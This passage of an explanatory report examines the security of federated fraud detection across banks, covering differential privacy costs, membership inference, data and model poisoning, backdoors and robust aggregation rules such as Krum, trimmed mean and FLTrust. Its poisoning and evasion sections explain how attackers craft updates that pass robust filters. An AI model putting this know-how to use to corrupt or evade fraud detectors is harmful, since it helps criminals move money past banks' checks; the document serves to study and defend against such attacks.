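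A better optimiser can recover some of the lost accuracy. Tang, Zhiyanov and Lécuyer (2025), in *On the Performance of Differentially Private Optimization with Heavy-Tail Class Imbalance*, trained a simple model on artificial data with 255 classes of very different sizes. Private gradient descent correctly classified all the training examples in the largest class, which had 1,024, but none in the classes with 128. Adding momentum, which carries over movement from earlier steps, raised accuracy on the 128-example classes to 41%. An optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, correcting for the privacy noise, reached 47% on those classes but only 9.5% on classes with eight examples. Some of the difficulty is unrelated to privacy, because plain gradient descent learns rare classes slowly even without noise.

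### Randomising account flags

In a vertical federation such as Starlit, the banks send flags on individual accounts, and they can protect them with a simpler method called randomised response. The bank reports each flag truthfully with probability

*p* = e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

and otherwise reports the opposite. At an epsilon of 1, *p* is 0.73. Suppose a bank has 10,000 accounts and has flagged 100 of them, or 1%. On average, it reports 73 of those flags correctly. It also reports 27% of the 9,900 unflagged accounts as flagged, which makes 2,663 false flags. Only 73 of 2,736 reported flags are true, or 2.7%, which is exactly the limit for an initial suspicion of 1%.

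| Epsilon | True flags reported | False flags reported | Share of reported flags that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73 | 2,663 | 2.7% |
| 3 | 95 | 470 | 17% |
| 5 | 99 | 66 | 60% |
| 10 | 100 | 0 or 1 | 99.6% |

The false flags do the most damage because far more accounts are unflagged than flagged. In their tests of Starlit, Abadi and colleagues found that even a small increase in the chance of turning a 0 into a 1 clearly lowered the model's AUPRC. They also found that randomised response worked better than a common alternative, which adds noise from a Laplace distribution and rounds the result to 0 or 1. At an epsilon of 1, the Laplace method gives the true value with a probability of only 0.70.

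The chances of the two kinds of error need not be equal. Starlit includes an optimisation method that searches for the best pair, given limits on epsilon and on the loss of accuracy. In the example above, the bank could cut the chance of turning a 0 into a 1 by a tenth, leaving about 2,396 false flags. To stay at an epsilon of 1, it could then report at most 66 of the 100 true flags. The share of reported flags that are true would still be at most 2.7%, because epsilon limits that share whatever the two probabilities are.

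Abadi and colleagues chose an epsilon of 10 for the final system. At that level, randomised response changes about one flag in 22,000, or roughly 23 across the 500,000 account records in the test data. Almost all the flags used to train Starlit were therefore unchanged, so its results are weak evidence of how well it would detect fraud with strong protection. The random changes would also barely protect customers if the network and the flag collector worked together.

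Repeated reports weaken the privacy guarantee. If an account appears in 50 payments and the bank randomises its flag afresh each time at an epsilon of 1, about 37 of the reports will be true. Anyone who can link the payments to the account can infer its flag from the majority and will almost always be right. The bank can avoid this by randomising each account's flag once and reusing the result.

### How much noise stops actual attacks?

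The guarantee of differential privacy holds even against an attacker who knows every other record and sees every noisy step of the training. Real attackers know less, so training with a large epsilon may stop attacks in practice even when the guarantee does not rule them out. Two studies from 2026 measured membership inference with and without noise.

Kuehne-Schlinkert used Texas100, a set of hospital records that researchers often use to test such attacks. The model was trained on 10,000 records without federation. The attack's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Bertoli (2026), in *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning*, used soybean gene data from a NIST red-team exercise with four participants. The attacker worked with one participant and tried to determine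 which of the others, if any, had trained on each of 73 records.

| Study | Epsilon | Attack's score | Score from guessing | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuehne-Schlinkert | No noise | 0.79 | 0.50 | 53% |
| Kuehne-Schlinkert | 8 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 42% |
| Kuehne-Schlinkert | 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 21% |
| Bertoli | No noise | 53% | About 26% | About 93% |
| Bertoli | 200 | 38% | About 26% | 80–85% |
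| Bertoli | 10 | 25% | About 26% | 16–47% |

An epsilon of 8 or 10 stopped most or all of the attack, although the formal guarantee at that level is very weak. A third study, *Improving Parameter-Efficient Federated Learning with Differentially Private Refactorization* (2026), found a similar pattern in federated training. An attack based on the model's loss did little better than chance at epsilons of 3 and 6, and noise at an epsilon of 9 still weakened it substantially.

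Differential privacy greatly reduced model performance in both studies in the table. In Bertoli's separate test of accuracy, the model at an epsilon of 10 often did no better than guessing among the four seed colours. The soybean data are an extreme case, with 125,767 gene variants per plant and only a few hundred plants. A model trained on such data easily memorises its training records and has few examples to outweigh the noise. Both problems are much smaller for a bank with 200,000 payments and 50 fields, which helps to explain why an epsilon of 10 lowered F1 by only 0.04 in the NVIDIA study.

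A failed attack is weaker evidence of privacy than a formal guarantee, because a better attack may succeed. Bertoli compared two attacks on one participant's model at an epsilon of 200, allowing each to wrongly flag at most 1% of records from outside the training data. A version of the attack by Carlini and colleagues found none of the 13 training records, so anyone who had tried only that attack would have concluded that the model was safe. Bertoli's attack, which combines several signals, found four. At an epsilon of 10, neither attack found any. Thirteen records are too few to estimate the attacks' success rates precisely.

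No comparable test exists for the NVIDIA fraud detector. Roth and colleagues measured how much the noise reduced fraud detection but did not attack the model with or without it. Their results therefore don't show whether an epsilon of 10 would have stopped an attack, or whether much would have leaked without the noise.

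## How can a participant or a fraudster corrupt the shared model?

A poisoning attack corrupts the shared model, whereas the attacks described so far try to read the banks' data. The attacker either gets false records into a bank's training data or changes the update that the bank sends. Because every member uses the same model, a weakness introduced at one bank can let fraud through at all of them.

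### Who would attack, and why

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | Likely aim |
|---|---|---|
| Insider at a bank | Fraud labels or training records, and for some technical staff the update | A bribe from criminals whose payments the model then ignores |
| Intruder in a bank's systems | Whatever the compromised systems handle, possibly including the update | A way to move stolen money through the other banks |
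| Dishonest member | Its records, its update and the dataset size it reports | Worse fraud detection at competing banks |
| Outside fraudster | Payments from their own or stolen accounts, and disputes about them | Frauds that banks come to treat as normal |

Insiders and intruders act through an honest bank, so the bank's reputation and its contract with the other members do not rule out an attack. An intruder could also steal from the compromised bank directly, which is simpler, so poisoning the model makes more sense if the money has to get past other banks' fraud checks too.

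A dishonest member has a weaker motive because it receives the corrupted model too. It could retrain its own copy on clean records, but its records may not cover the frauds it joined the federation to learn about. Even so, Panth and Nigam assume in their design for cross-bank fraud detection that a member bank may send random noise, altered numbers or an update that plants a backdoor. A backdoor is a flaw that appears only on payments with a pattern the attacker has chosen.

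### Poisoning the data

*When AI Meets Wall Street* (Zeng, Zhao et al., 2026), a survey of attacks on financial AI, classifies data poisoning by what the attacker changes. An attacker can change the values of certain fields, plant new records, or alter the labels, for instance by marking known frauds as legitimate. The bank then trains as usual and sends an update correctly calculated from false data.

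The earlier example of a jointly trained decision tree shows how much false labels can change a prediction. At one leaf, Bank A had 10 frauds among 40 payments and Bank B had 50 among 60. Their combined totals, *G* = −10 and *H* = 25, gave the leaf a fraud probability of 59%. If an insider at Bank B swaps the labels, the bank appears to have 10 frauds and 50 legitimate payments. Its *G* changes from −20 to 20, and the combined *G* becomes 30. The leaf's value is then −30/26 = −1.15, a fraud probability of 24%, although 60% of these payments are fraudulent.

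An attacker's influence on the detection of one type of fraud depends on how many of the known cases they can relabel. *Federated Art Chase* (2026) demonstrates this with attackers who relabelled pictures of circles as donuts. When half the participants were malicious and held 50.1% of all the training data, the attack had almost no effect. But when three of ten participants were malicious and held 64.3% of the circles, the model misread 12.6% of the circles in the test. A small bank that has most of the known cases of a new scam could therefore damage detection of that scam more than its size suggests. It could also withhold the cases, and the other banks would never learn from them.

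### Poisoning from outside the bank

An outside fraudster can affect a bank's labels without being able to edit them. The bank normally treats a payment as legitimate if nobody flags or disputes it, so an undetected fraud can become a training example of normal behaviour.

*Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) simulates a fraudster who exploits a bank's retraining. The fraudster studies the victims' spending, builds a substitute for the bank's detector and submits only frauds that the substitute accepts. When the bank retrains on the frauds it missed, its detector becomes more tolerant of similar payments, and the fraudster can steal more. The study used legitimate transactions from two real bank datasets and added synthetic frauds against thirty victims.

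A fraudster who knew everything about the detector went unnoticed and stole up to €1 million. When the fraudster had partial or no knowledge of it, the bank detected the attack between 55% and 91% of the time. These attacks still lasted up to a couple of months, and the average theft ranged from €41,995 to €388,342 across settings.

Paladini and colleagues also tested a defence in which the bank creates artificial frauds of this kind and trains its detector on the ones it misses, correctly labelled. Against a fraudster with limited knowledge, this sometimes stopped the attack completely and otherwise reduced the average theft by 32% to 96%. It also increased false alarms by 13% to 83%, depending on the model.

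Many victims notice the theft and report it, which lets the bank correct the label. The method should therefore work best for frauds that victims discover late, such as investment scams.

A fraudster can also cause the opposite error by disputing genuine payments. If the bank believes the claims, it trains the model to treat ordinary purchases as fraud. Enough false disputes could cause so many false alarms that the bank raises its threshold for flagging payments, letting more real fraud through. But the fraudster needs an account and a plausible story for each dispute, and repeated claims would draw attention.

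Paladini and colleagues attacked single banks' fraud detectors. In a federation, other members' honest records would dilute false examples planted at one bank. But a fraudster with accounts at several banks could plant examples at all of them, and a pattern that one bank's model has learned to accept could lower fraud scores at other banks. No study appears to have measured which effect is stronger.

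### Poisoning the update

In model poisoning, the attacker changes the update itself. This can do more damage than false data, because training on any data can produce only certain updates. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an operation that outputs the larger of two numbers. Its gradient with respect to either number is 0 or 1 whatever the data, but an attacker who writes the update directly can enter any value.

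*PVBRF-ID* (2026), a study of intrusion detection on oilfield networks, compared the two kinds of attack under FedAvg. Without an attack, the joint model's macro-F1 (the average F1 across all classes of traffic) was 0.706, compared with 0.536 for models trained at single sites. When 20% of participants flipped labels, the joint model's score fell by only 0.033 and was still much better than that of local training. When attackers reversed their updates, so that an increase to a weight became a decrease, macro-F1 fell to 0.091.

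The effect of a false update depends on the attacker's share of the average. If the attacker has a share *p* and sends a change of *a* for some weight, while the other members' changes average *h*, then

shared change = (1 − *p*)·*h* + *p*·*a*

Suppose the honest members would raise the weight by 0.04 and the attacker wants to lower it by 0.10. If the attacker is one of five equal banks, it has *p* = 0.2 and would have to send a change of −0.66. If it is one of a thousand equal phones, it has *p* = 0.001 and would have to send about −140. The server could easily spot a change of −140, but −0.66 is smaller in size than the +0.70 that the smallest bank honestly sent in the first example of federated averaging.

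Unlike a phone, the bank also takes part in every round, so it can repeat the attack or spread it over many small changes.

A bank can increase its share by lying about how much data it has, because the server never sees the records and so cannot count them. In the same example, the smallest bank had 100,000 of the 1,000,000 payments, or 10%. If it claims 900,000, its share rises to 50%, and the averaged weight rises from 0.54 to 0.83 even though the bank's update is the same.

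### What one hospital can do to a small federation

Hospital data provide some of the best evidence on small federations, because researchers can divide the records by the institutions that collected them. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) let each member of three medical federations attack in turn, using methods such as flipped labels, reversed updates and random noise. When the members' updates were averaged with equal weight, one attacker lowered the model's score by a mean of 6.6 points in a heart-disease federation of four hospitals, 8.8 points in a breast-cancer federation of six regions and 9.4 points in a skin-lesion federation of six centres.

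When a bank or hospital attacks, it damages the shared model and also deprives the federation of the honest data it would have contributed. Malkani separated these two losses by running each federation again without the attacker. The table shows the results for attacks by a large member when the server weighted members by their number of records.

| Attacker | Share of records | Points lost from missing data | Further points lost to the attack |
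|---|---|---|---|
| Cleveland, heart disease | 40.9% | 1.9 | 15.7 |
| North-eastern US, breast cancer | 28.6% | 3.5 | 25.8 |
| Largest skin-lesion centre | 53.4% | 15.9 | 17.6 |

If that centre had just left, the federation would still have lost almost half of the skin-lesion points. In the other two cases, the attack caused nearly all the damage. The scores measure different things, so the 25.8-point loss in the breast-cancer federation does not mean that it was the most vulnerable. The models were also simple and linear, and the members reported their dataset sizes honestly. Malkani expects some defences that weight members by dataset size to fail sooner when members report false sizes.

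### General damage and backdoors

Some attacks make a detector worse at everything. Shejwalkar and colleagues suggest that a competitor might want this and point out that a modest decline is hard to notice. A company whose model is 80% accurate may not know that the model could have reached 85%.

A backdoor is more useful to a criminal than a general attack. In the earlier scoring example, the detector catches 800 of 1,000 frauds and raises 800 false alarms. A general attack that halved the number of frauds caught would reduce it to 400. A backdoor could make the detector miss only frauds with a particular pattern. If 10 of the 1,000 frauds had that pattern and the detector used to catch eight of them, it would still catch 792 frauds.

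| Model | Frauds caught | Frauds missed | False alarms | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 800 | 200 | 800 | 0.615 |
| General damage | 400 | 600 | 800 | 0.364 |
| Backdoor | 792 | 208 | 800 | 0.611 |

The backdoor lowers F1 by 0.004, which the banks could easily mistake for ordinary variation between training runs. If the attacker has never used the pattern before, it may not appear in the test data, and then every score stays the same. Once the banks start using the model, the attacker can send as many payments with the pattern as they like.

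The model can learn such an exception because honest banks have few or no records with the pattern, so their training does little to correct it. The model can also learn a rare fraud from one member in this way, which makes it hard to remove harmful exceptions without also losing useful knowledge.

Kennedy and colleagues give the example of a backdoor that makes a model ignore money laundering through a certain account. This would work only if the model used account numbers, and it would become useless once a bank froze the account. A backdoor triggered by a combination of ordinary payment details would last longer. But Paladini and colleagues explain that fraudsters directly control only a few details, such as the amount, the recipient and the time. The bank calculates many of the model's other inputs from the customer's history, which limits the patterns a fraudster can produce on demand.

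Backdoors are also possible in vertical federations, where the attacker may not have the labels. In *Practical and General Backdoor Attacks against Vertical Federated Learning* (2023), the attacker uses gradients to work out which records belong to the same category, then poisons some of them. After the attacker poisoned 1% of the data, the backdoor worked more than 93% of the time, and the model's ordinary accuracy barely changed. A system such as Starlit, which encrypts the gradients, should make it harder for the attacker to work out which records belong together.

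### Tests on fraud data

*Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (Nayak, 2024) comes closest to a direct test on a federation for fraud detection. But its 12,000 records are synthetic and only resemble fraud data, and about 30% belong to the rarer class, a far higher rate than in real payments. Twenty simulated institutions trained a model with FedAvg, and five of them reversed their updates and doubled the size of those updates.

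| | Accuracy | F1 on the rarer class | Approximate recall on the rarer class |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.841 | 0.722 | 69% |
| Five of 20 attack | 0.677 | 0.030 | 2% |

Nayak does not report recall, so the values in the last column are calculated from the accuracy, F1 and class sizes. The attack made the detector useless, since a model that never flagged anything would have been slightly more accurate, at about 70%.

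Arithmetic helps to explain the collapse. If fifteen institutions sent the same honest update and five sent that update doubled and reversed, the total would be 15 − 10 = 5, which divided by 20 is a quarter of the normal step. If more than a third of the institutions attacked this way, the average would point in the wrong direction. Nayak measured an accuracy of 0.32 with 35% attacking.

Accuracy stayed near its normal level when fewer than about 20% of institutions attacked. This offers limited reassurance because Nayak reports only accuracy for these cases, and accuracy may hardly change even when recall falls sharply. One of five banks could also multiply its false update by more than two.

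No published study appears to have poisoned a federation trained on real fraud records and reported how many frauds the model missed. Tests of label flipping on images give some idea of the possible loss of recall. In *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020), recall on the targeted class fell by about 10% when 4% of participants were malicious and by about 20% when 10% were. With 30% malicious, it fell to 19.7% on one image dataset but only to 58.2% on another, so results from images cannot predict the loss for a particular fraud detector.

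### Why one joint model survived

Muallem, Kausar and colleagues reported a more encouraging result for network intrusion detection in *BRFID* (September 2026). They trained a detector with three participants and flipped some of the labels at one of them.

| Labels flipped | Attacker's own accuracy | Joint model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.96% | 99.96% |
| 20% | 99.82% | 99.94% |
| 40% | 97.65% | 99.94% |
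| 60% | 84.33% | 99.96% |

The drop to 84.33% accuracy is worse than it looks, because roughly 20% of the traffic in this public dataset comes from attacks, and a detector that never raised an alarm would be about 80% accurate. If all the errors were missed attacks, the poisoned detector missed around 78% of attacks.

The paper describes flipping a random 60% of all the participant's labels, but this doesn't fit the result. Most labels of both kinds would be wrong, so accuracy should fall far below 50%. The figures make more sense if the participant relabelled 60% of the attacks as harmless and left the other labels alone.

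The joint model withstood the poisoning because the server combined the participants' decision trees by vote instead of averaging model updates. Each participant grew 100 trees on its own data, and all 300 voted on each connection, so the 200 trees from honest participants could outvote the 100 poisoned ones. The poisoned trees also had no effect on how the others grew. Under FedAvg, by contrast, every participant starts the next round from an average that includes the poisoned update. Muallem and colleagues therefore warn that their result does not hold for all federated systems, and they expect poisoning to harm FedAvg.

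The honest participants also needed little help, because their own detectors were already about 99.9% accurate and the researchers had given them some examples of every type of attack. In a federation of banks, the honest members may be unsure about a fraud that mainly affects the attacker's bank. Suppose 120 of 200 honest trees flag a payment, which would be a majority on their own. If 100 poisoned trees all vote that the payment is legitimate, flagging it takes 151 of the 300 votes, and the 120 are no longer enough.

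Muallem and colleagues suggest that a server could detect the attacker by testing each participant's trees on a shared set of examples. When at least 40% of labels were flipped, the attacker's accuracy was clearly lower than the other participants'. A well-made backdoor would not cause such a drop. The study also reports only one run, so it doesn't show how much the results vary.

### How realistic is the threat?

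Shejwalkar and colleagues, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Google, argue that researchers exaggerate the danger of poisoning to systems in real use. Many studies assume that the attacker controls a quarter or more of the participants. For Google's phone keyboard, which has about a billion installations, the attacker would need to control roughly 250 million phones or more.

"Back to the Drawing Board: A Critical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Production Federated ..." puts the realistic limit for an attacker at poisoning the data on 0.1% of phones or the updates from 0.01%. The limit for updates is lower because changing them requires breaking into the phone. At these levels, the server selects no compromised phones in most rounds. On an image task, data poisoning reduced the accuracy of plain averaging from 86.6% to 85.1%, and model poisoning reduced it to 82.9%. On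 shopping records, model poisoning had a larger effect, reducing accuracy from 85.4% to 76.4%. Simple defences, such as a limit on the size of each update, kept the loss of accuracy at these levels to 1% or less.

In a simulated federation of 50 institutions, data poisoning had no effect on plain averaging, whether the compromised customers were spread evenly or concentrated in a few institutions. The researchers did not test model poisoning, which they consider impractical in this setting. They argue that an attacker would have to break into an organisation with professionally maintained software and stay there during training, whereas a typical data theft is over quickly and changes nothing. Members have also signed contracts and would risk legal action if they cheated.

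The simulation is a poor guide to a federation of five banks. One of five equal banks contributes 20% of the average, whereas one of 50 equal institutions contributes only 2%, and the other 49 can outweigh its false data. The researchers also studied only attacks that cause general damage. They acknowledge that simple label flipping can plant a backdoor even when the server uses the latest defences, so their conclusion does not cover backdoors, which would probably interest a fraudster most.

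The argument that contracts deter attacks is stronger, but it applies mainly to a bank's management. A contract does little to deter an intruder or a bribed employee. The hospital results also show that an attack on a small federation does not require several members to collude.

No one appears to have published a direct reply to the 2021 paper, but the later experiments weaken its case for small federations. Malkani also notes that a corrupted update need not come from an attacker. Faulty hardware, badly calibrated equipment or a mistake in converting labels can produce one, and banks can make similar mistakes.

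The experiments show what an attacker could do, but they don't measure how often anyone would try. There appears to be no public report of a poisoned bank federation, though so few federations are in live use that the lack of reports is little evidence about the risk. A group of banks therefore has good reason to plan for one corrupted member, and much less reason to assume that a quarter of its members will attack.

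### Searching a copy of the model

A member can also help criminals without poisoning anything. An insider or intruder at one bank could run invented payments through the bank's copy of the shared model until some got low fraud scores. The other banks would not see these attempts.

In the tests by Paladini and colleagues, a fraudster with full knowledge of the detector avoided detection altogether. A federation of five banks has at least five copies of the model to protect, and a fraudster needs to steal only one of them. Banks can make a stolen copy less useful by adding their own rules and setting different thresholds, which can't be learned from the shared model.

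## Can the server filter out corrupted updates when banks are few and differ?

If the server simply averages the banks' updates, one dishonest bank can set the shared model's weights to almost anything. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) proved this in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* for every weighted average that gives each participant a nonzero weight. Researchers call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything, whether through malice or malfunction. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that limits the effect of outlying updates.

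Suppose five equal banks send these changes for one weight: 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 3.0 and −10. The first four banks are honest, and the fourth sends 3.0 because it alone has seen a new fraud. The fifth is an attacker. The honest banks' average is 1.5, but the attacker pulls the mean of all five values down to −0.8.

### Five ways to limit an attacker

Norm clipping shrinks any update that is longer than a limit *M*:

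clipped update = *g* / max(1, ‖*g*‖/*M*)

The length ‖*g*‖ is normally computed over all the weights together. In this example with one weight, a limit of 3 turns −10 into −3, and the average becomes 0.6. The attack no longer reverses the change, but it still exactly cancels the fourth bank's contribution.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed two rules that treat each weight separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, here 1.0. The trimmed mean drops the *k* highest and *k* lowest of *n* values and averages the rest:

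trimmed mean = (sum of the remaining values) / (*n* − 2*k*)

With *k* = 1, the trimmed mean is (0.9 + 1.0 + 1.1)/3 = 1.0. The trimmed mean and the median both remove the attacker's value, but they also remove the only information about the new fraud. This happens even when nobody attacks. If the fifth bank honestly sent 1.0, the mean would be 1.4 and the median would still be 1.0.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, looks at whole updates. If the server expects up to *f* attackers, it scores each update by its distance from its nearest neighbours:

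score(*i*) = sum of ‖*g*ᵢ − *g*ⱼ‖² over the *n* − *f* − 2 updates closest to *g*ᵢ

Krum then uses only the update with the lowest score. With five banks and one attacker, each update's score is the sum of its squared distances to the two nearest updates. The score is 0.02 for the update of 1.0, 7.61 for 3.0 and 239.81 for −10, so Krum also gives 1.0. The variant Multi-Krum averages several of the lowest-scoring updates. If it keeps four, it drops only the −10 and gives 1.5, the average of the honest updates.

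Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *FLTrust*, have the server train on a small, clean reference dataset of its own. In each round, the server compares the direction of every participant's update with the direction of its own update, *g*₀. The trust score is the cosine of the angle between them, or zero if the cosine is negative:

trust score = max(0, *g*ᵢ · *g*₀ / (‖*g*ᵢ‖ · ‖*g*₀‖))

The server rescales every update to the length of *g*₀ and takes an average weighted by trust score. An attacker therefore gains nothing by sending a very large update, and an update that points the wrong way has no effect.

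Trust scoring can weaken an honest bank's update about a new fraud. Suppose the model has two weights, one for familiar frauds and one for the new fraud. Three honest banks and the server's reference data give the update (1, 0), while a fourth honest bank gives (1, 3). The fourth bank's trust score is only 0.32, and the new-fraud weight changes by 0.09, compared with 0.75 in a plain average of the four banks' updates. Examples of the new fraud in the reference dataset would help, but only the fourth bank has any.

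The rules make different assumptions about attackers:

| Rule | What it assumes | Fewest banks needed with one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Norm clipping | No fixed number of attackers, but each can still move the average by up to *M*/*n* per round | No fixed minimum |
| Median | Fewer than half the banks attack | 3 |
| Trimmed mean | At most *k* banks attack, and *k* is less than half the total | 3 |
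| Krum | At most *f* banks attack, out of at least 2*f* + 3 | 5 |
| Trust scores | Any number may attack, but the server is honest and its reference data are clean and representative | 1 honest bank |

Krum therefore needs five banks to defend against one attacker and seven to defend against two. The median at least counts each bank once, so a bank gains nothing by exaggerating the size of its dataset.

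### Why an informative bank looks like an attacker

Yin and colleagues assume that all records come from one distribution and every participant has the same number. Under these assumptions, the best achievable error shrinks as each participant gets more records, because honest updates move closer together and a distant one is easier to spot. But more records don't make a private bank's customers resemble a high-street bank's. Blanchard and colleagues also assume that honest updates come from one distribution. The conference version of their paper, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017), even lists "biases in local datasets" with software bugs and attackers as failures that a system should withstand.

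A better formula cannot solve the problem. Suppose four banks send 1.0 and one sends 3.0. If the bank that sent 3.0 is the attacker, the right answer is 1.0. If the attacker is one of the other four, the honest updates are 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 and 3.0, and the right answer is their average, 1.5. The server receives the same five numbers in both cases, so any formula will give the same answer in both and be wrong in at least one.

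Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, give the general limit. They measure a rule by its worst squared error, divided by the variance of the honest updates. No rule can guarantee a value below

*f* / (*n* − 2*f*)

With one attacker, the limit is 1/3 for five banks, 1/18 for 20 and 1 for three. The five-bank example reaches the limit exactly, with a squared error of 0.25 and an honest variance of 0.75. The error also grows with the differences between honest banks, so a federation with few, very different members is in the worst position.

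The same paper contains the first proof that Multi-Krum is robust. For five banks, one attacker and four updates kept, the paper's bounds place Multi-Krum's worst case between 1.3 and 4.4. That is at least four times the theoretical minimum, even though Multi-Krum did best in the example with the −10.

*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) notes that the median, trimmed mean and Krum rely heavily on honest participants having similar data. According to *ProDiGy* (2025), attackers can exploit differences between honest updates, and their own updates become harder to tell from honest ones as those differences grow. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues also warn in their survey that uneven data undermines robust aggregation.

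Nayak simulated 20 institutions, five of them attackers, and tested a trimmed mean, in which the server dropped the six highest and six lowest values for each weight before averaging the rest. At least seven of those twelve values came from honest institutions. The trimmed mean raised F1 from 0.030 to 0.393, still well below the 0.722 without an attack. The accuracy and F1 imply that the model caught about 25% of the rarer class, up from 2%. Nayak doesn't report F1 for the trimmed mean without attackers, so it is unclear how much of the remaining loss came from the filtering.

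### Attacks that stay within the rules

An attacker who knows the rule won't send −10. *SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Heyi Zhang, Yule Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes several attacks that look like honest variation. In one, Min-Sum, the attacker chooses an update whose total squared distance from the honest updates is no greater than that of the most unusual honest update.

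If the honest banks sent only 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, this attacker would have to stay between 0.9 and 1.1. Once the fourth bank sends 3.0, the attacker can send anything from 0 to 3.0 without looking more unusual than that bank. Suppose it sends 0:

| Rule | Result if the attacker sends −10 | Result if the attacker sends 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | −0.8 | 1.2 |
| Norm clipping, limit 3 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Median | 1.0 | 1.0 |
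| Trimmed mean, *k* = 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Multi-Krum, four kept | 1.5 | 0.75 |

Multi-Krum now keeps the attacker's update and drops the informative bank's, which halves the result. The plain mean comes closest to the honest average of 1.5. Robust rules are most useful against crude attacks and faults, and can do more harm than good against a subtle attacker.

The attacker needs some idea of what the honest banks will send. If it is a member bank, it can estimate this from its own data and from earlier changes in the shared model. It can also copy one honest bank's typical update, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues call a mimic attack. Each copy counts that bank's customers one more time, and no filter can distinguish it from an honest update.

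Not every published attack suits a small federation. The attack in "A Little Is Enough" shifts each weight slightly, by a multiple of the usual variation between participants. With one attacker among five participants, its formula for the largest shift that should avoid detection gives zero. However, the attack assumes that honest updates follow a bell curve, and the updates of five very different banks may not.

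Krum has failed in tests against tailored attacks. In a test with ten participants in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018), the server chose the malicious participant's update in 26 of 40 rounds. The model still performed well on its normal task, so its overall score would not have revealed the attack. Cao and colleagues report that another attack raised Krum's error rate on handwritten digits from 10% to 90%. Their method kept the error at 4%, even when 60% of participants colluded in an attack designed against it.

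That is strong evidence that the method withstands adaptive attackers, but the reference data fitted the task well. Cao and colleagues used fewer than 100 examples and found that the method works if these don't differ too much from the overall training data. At a fraud rate of 0.5%, a random sample of 100 payments would contain no fraud about 60% of the time. The server would need confirmed frauds deliberately chosen from several banks, which the banks may be unwilling to share.

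Results also depend on which attacks researchers try. Zhang, Liu and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 17 defences in 2,040 combinations of settings. The most damaging model-poisoning attacks included the subtler ones, such as Min-Sum, on handwritten digits, and random noise and reversed updates on photographs. P V, Gupta and colleagues (2026) complain in *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* that defences are hard to compare because studies use such different data, attacks and measures.

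### Grouping updates and using history

Bucketing is one proposed remedy for differing data. The server shuffles the updates, averages them in small groups and applies a robust rule to the averages. Because each average combines updates from different participants, the averages of honest groups resemble each other more than individual honest updates do.

Grouping works poorly with five banks, which can be divided into two pairs and a single bank in 15 ways. With the original values, the median of the group averages has a mean of 0.99 across all 15, so grouping recovers none of the fourth bank's information. An attacker also contaminates its whole group. For bucketing with Krum, Zhang, Liu and colleagues give the condition 2*f* + 2 < *n*/*S*, where *S* is the group size. Even with groups of two, a federation would need nine banks to tolerate one attacker.

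Nearest-neighbour mixing replaces each update with an average of the updates closest to it. In the five-bank example, averaging each update with its three nearest neighbours and then taking the median gives 1.5 if the attacker sends −10, but 0.75 if it sends 0. Multi-Krum gives the same results for the same reason.

A second remedy uses the history of each bank's updates. *Delayed Momentum Aggregation* (2025) explains that an attacker can add a small error in every round, always within the normal variation, and let the errors accumulate. In the five-bank example, an attacker can place the median anywhere between 1.0 and 1.1. A shift of 0.1 in each of 20 rounds would add up to 2.0 if honest training didn't correct any of it.

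To make such errors easier to detect, each bank can send a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum:

new momentum = β · old momentum + (1 − β) · new gradient

With β = 0.9, momentum reduces random variation between batches to about 23% of its original size. This makes honest updates steadier, so an attacker's updates are harder to disguise as noise. However, momentum does not reduce lasting differences between banks. If the fourth bank's gradient is 3.0 in every round, its momentum also approaches 3.0.

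The server can also use the previous round's result. Centred clipping starts from that result and limits how far each bank can pull the new one away from it. If the previous result was 1.0 and the limit is 0.5, the fourth bank pulls up by 0.5, the attacker pulls down by 0.5, and the result stays at 1.0.

*KeTS* (2025) gives each participant a trust score that takes its past contributions into account, to avoid penalising honest outliers. It did better than existing defences against six attacks on two image datasets. Such a method might tolerate a private bank whose updates always differ from the others. It could have more trouble with a bank that suddenly encounters a new fraud, because that bank's updates change just when they are most useful.

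### FedGuard: testing what a model has learned

Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *FedGuard*, avoid comparing honest participants with each other. The server gives all participants the same few examples to train on alongside their own data, and then checks whether each returned model has learned them:

1. Before training begins, the server trains 100 practice models on the shared examples. Some are honest and others imitate known attacks.
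2. It picks one honest practice model as a reference and measures how far the others' predictions differ from it on the shared examples.
3. It trains a simple classifier to separate honest from malicious models using these differences.
4. In each round, it applies the classifier to the participants' models and averages only those that pass.

The method uses membership inference as a defence. An unpoisoned model should make confident predictions on the shared payments, and poisoning tends to reduce that confidence. A bank with unusual customers could pass this test if its model also learned the shared payments.

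In the test of FedGuard, 27 of the 30 participants were malicious and used seven attacks at once. The table shows accuracy on very uneven data. Loss-based rejection keeps the updates that most reduce the error on a clean test set.

| Method | Handwritten digits | Clothing | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging, no attack | 97.3% | 85.9% | 99.2% |
| FedGuard | 92.9% | 84.3% | 87.3% |
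| Loss-based rejection | 9.6% | 9.8% | 86.7% |
| Median | 64.0% | 56.1% | 0.3% |
| FLTrust | 27.4% | 46.6% | 0.3% |

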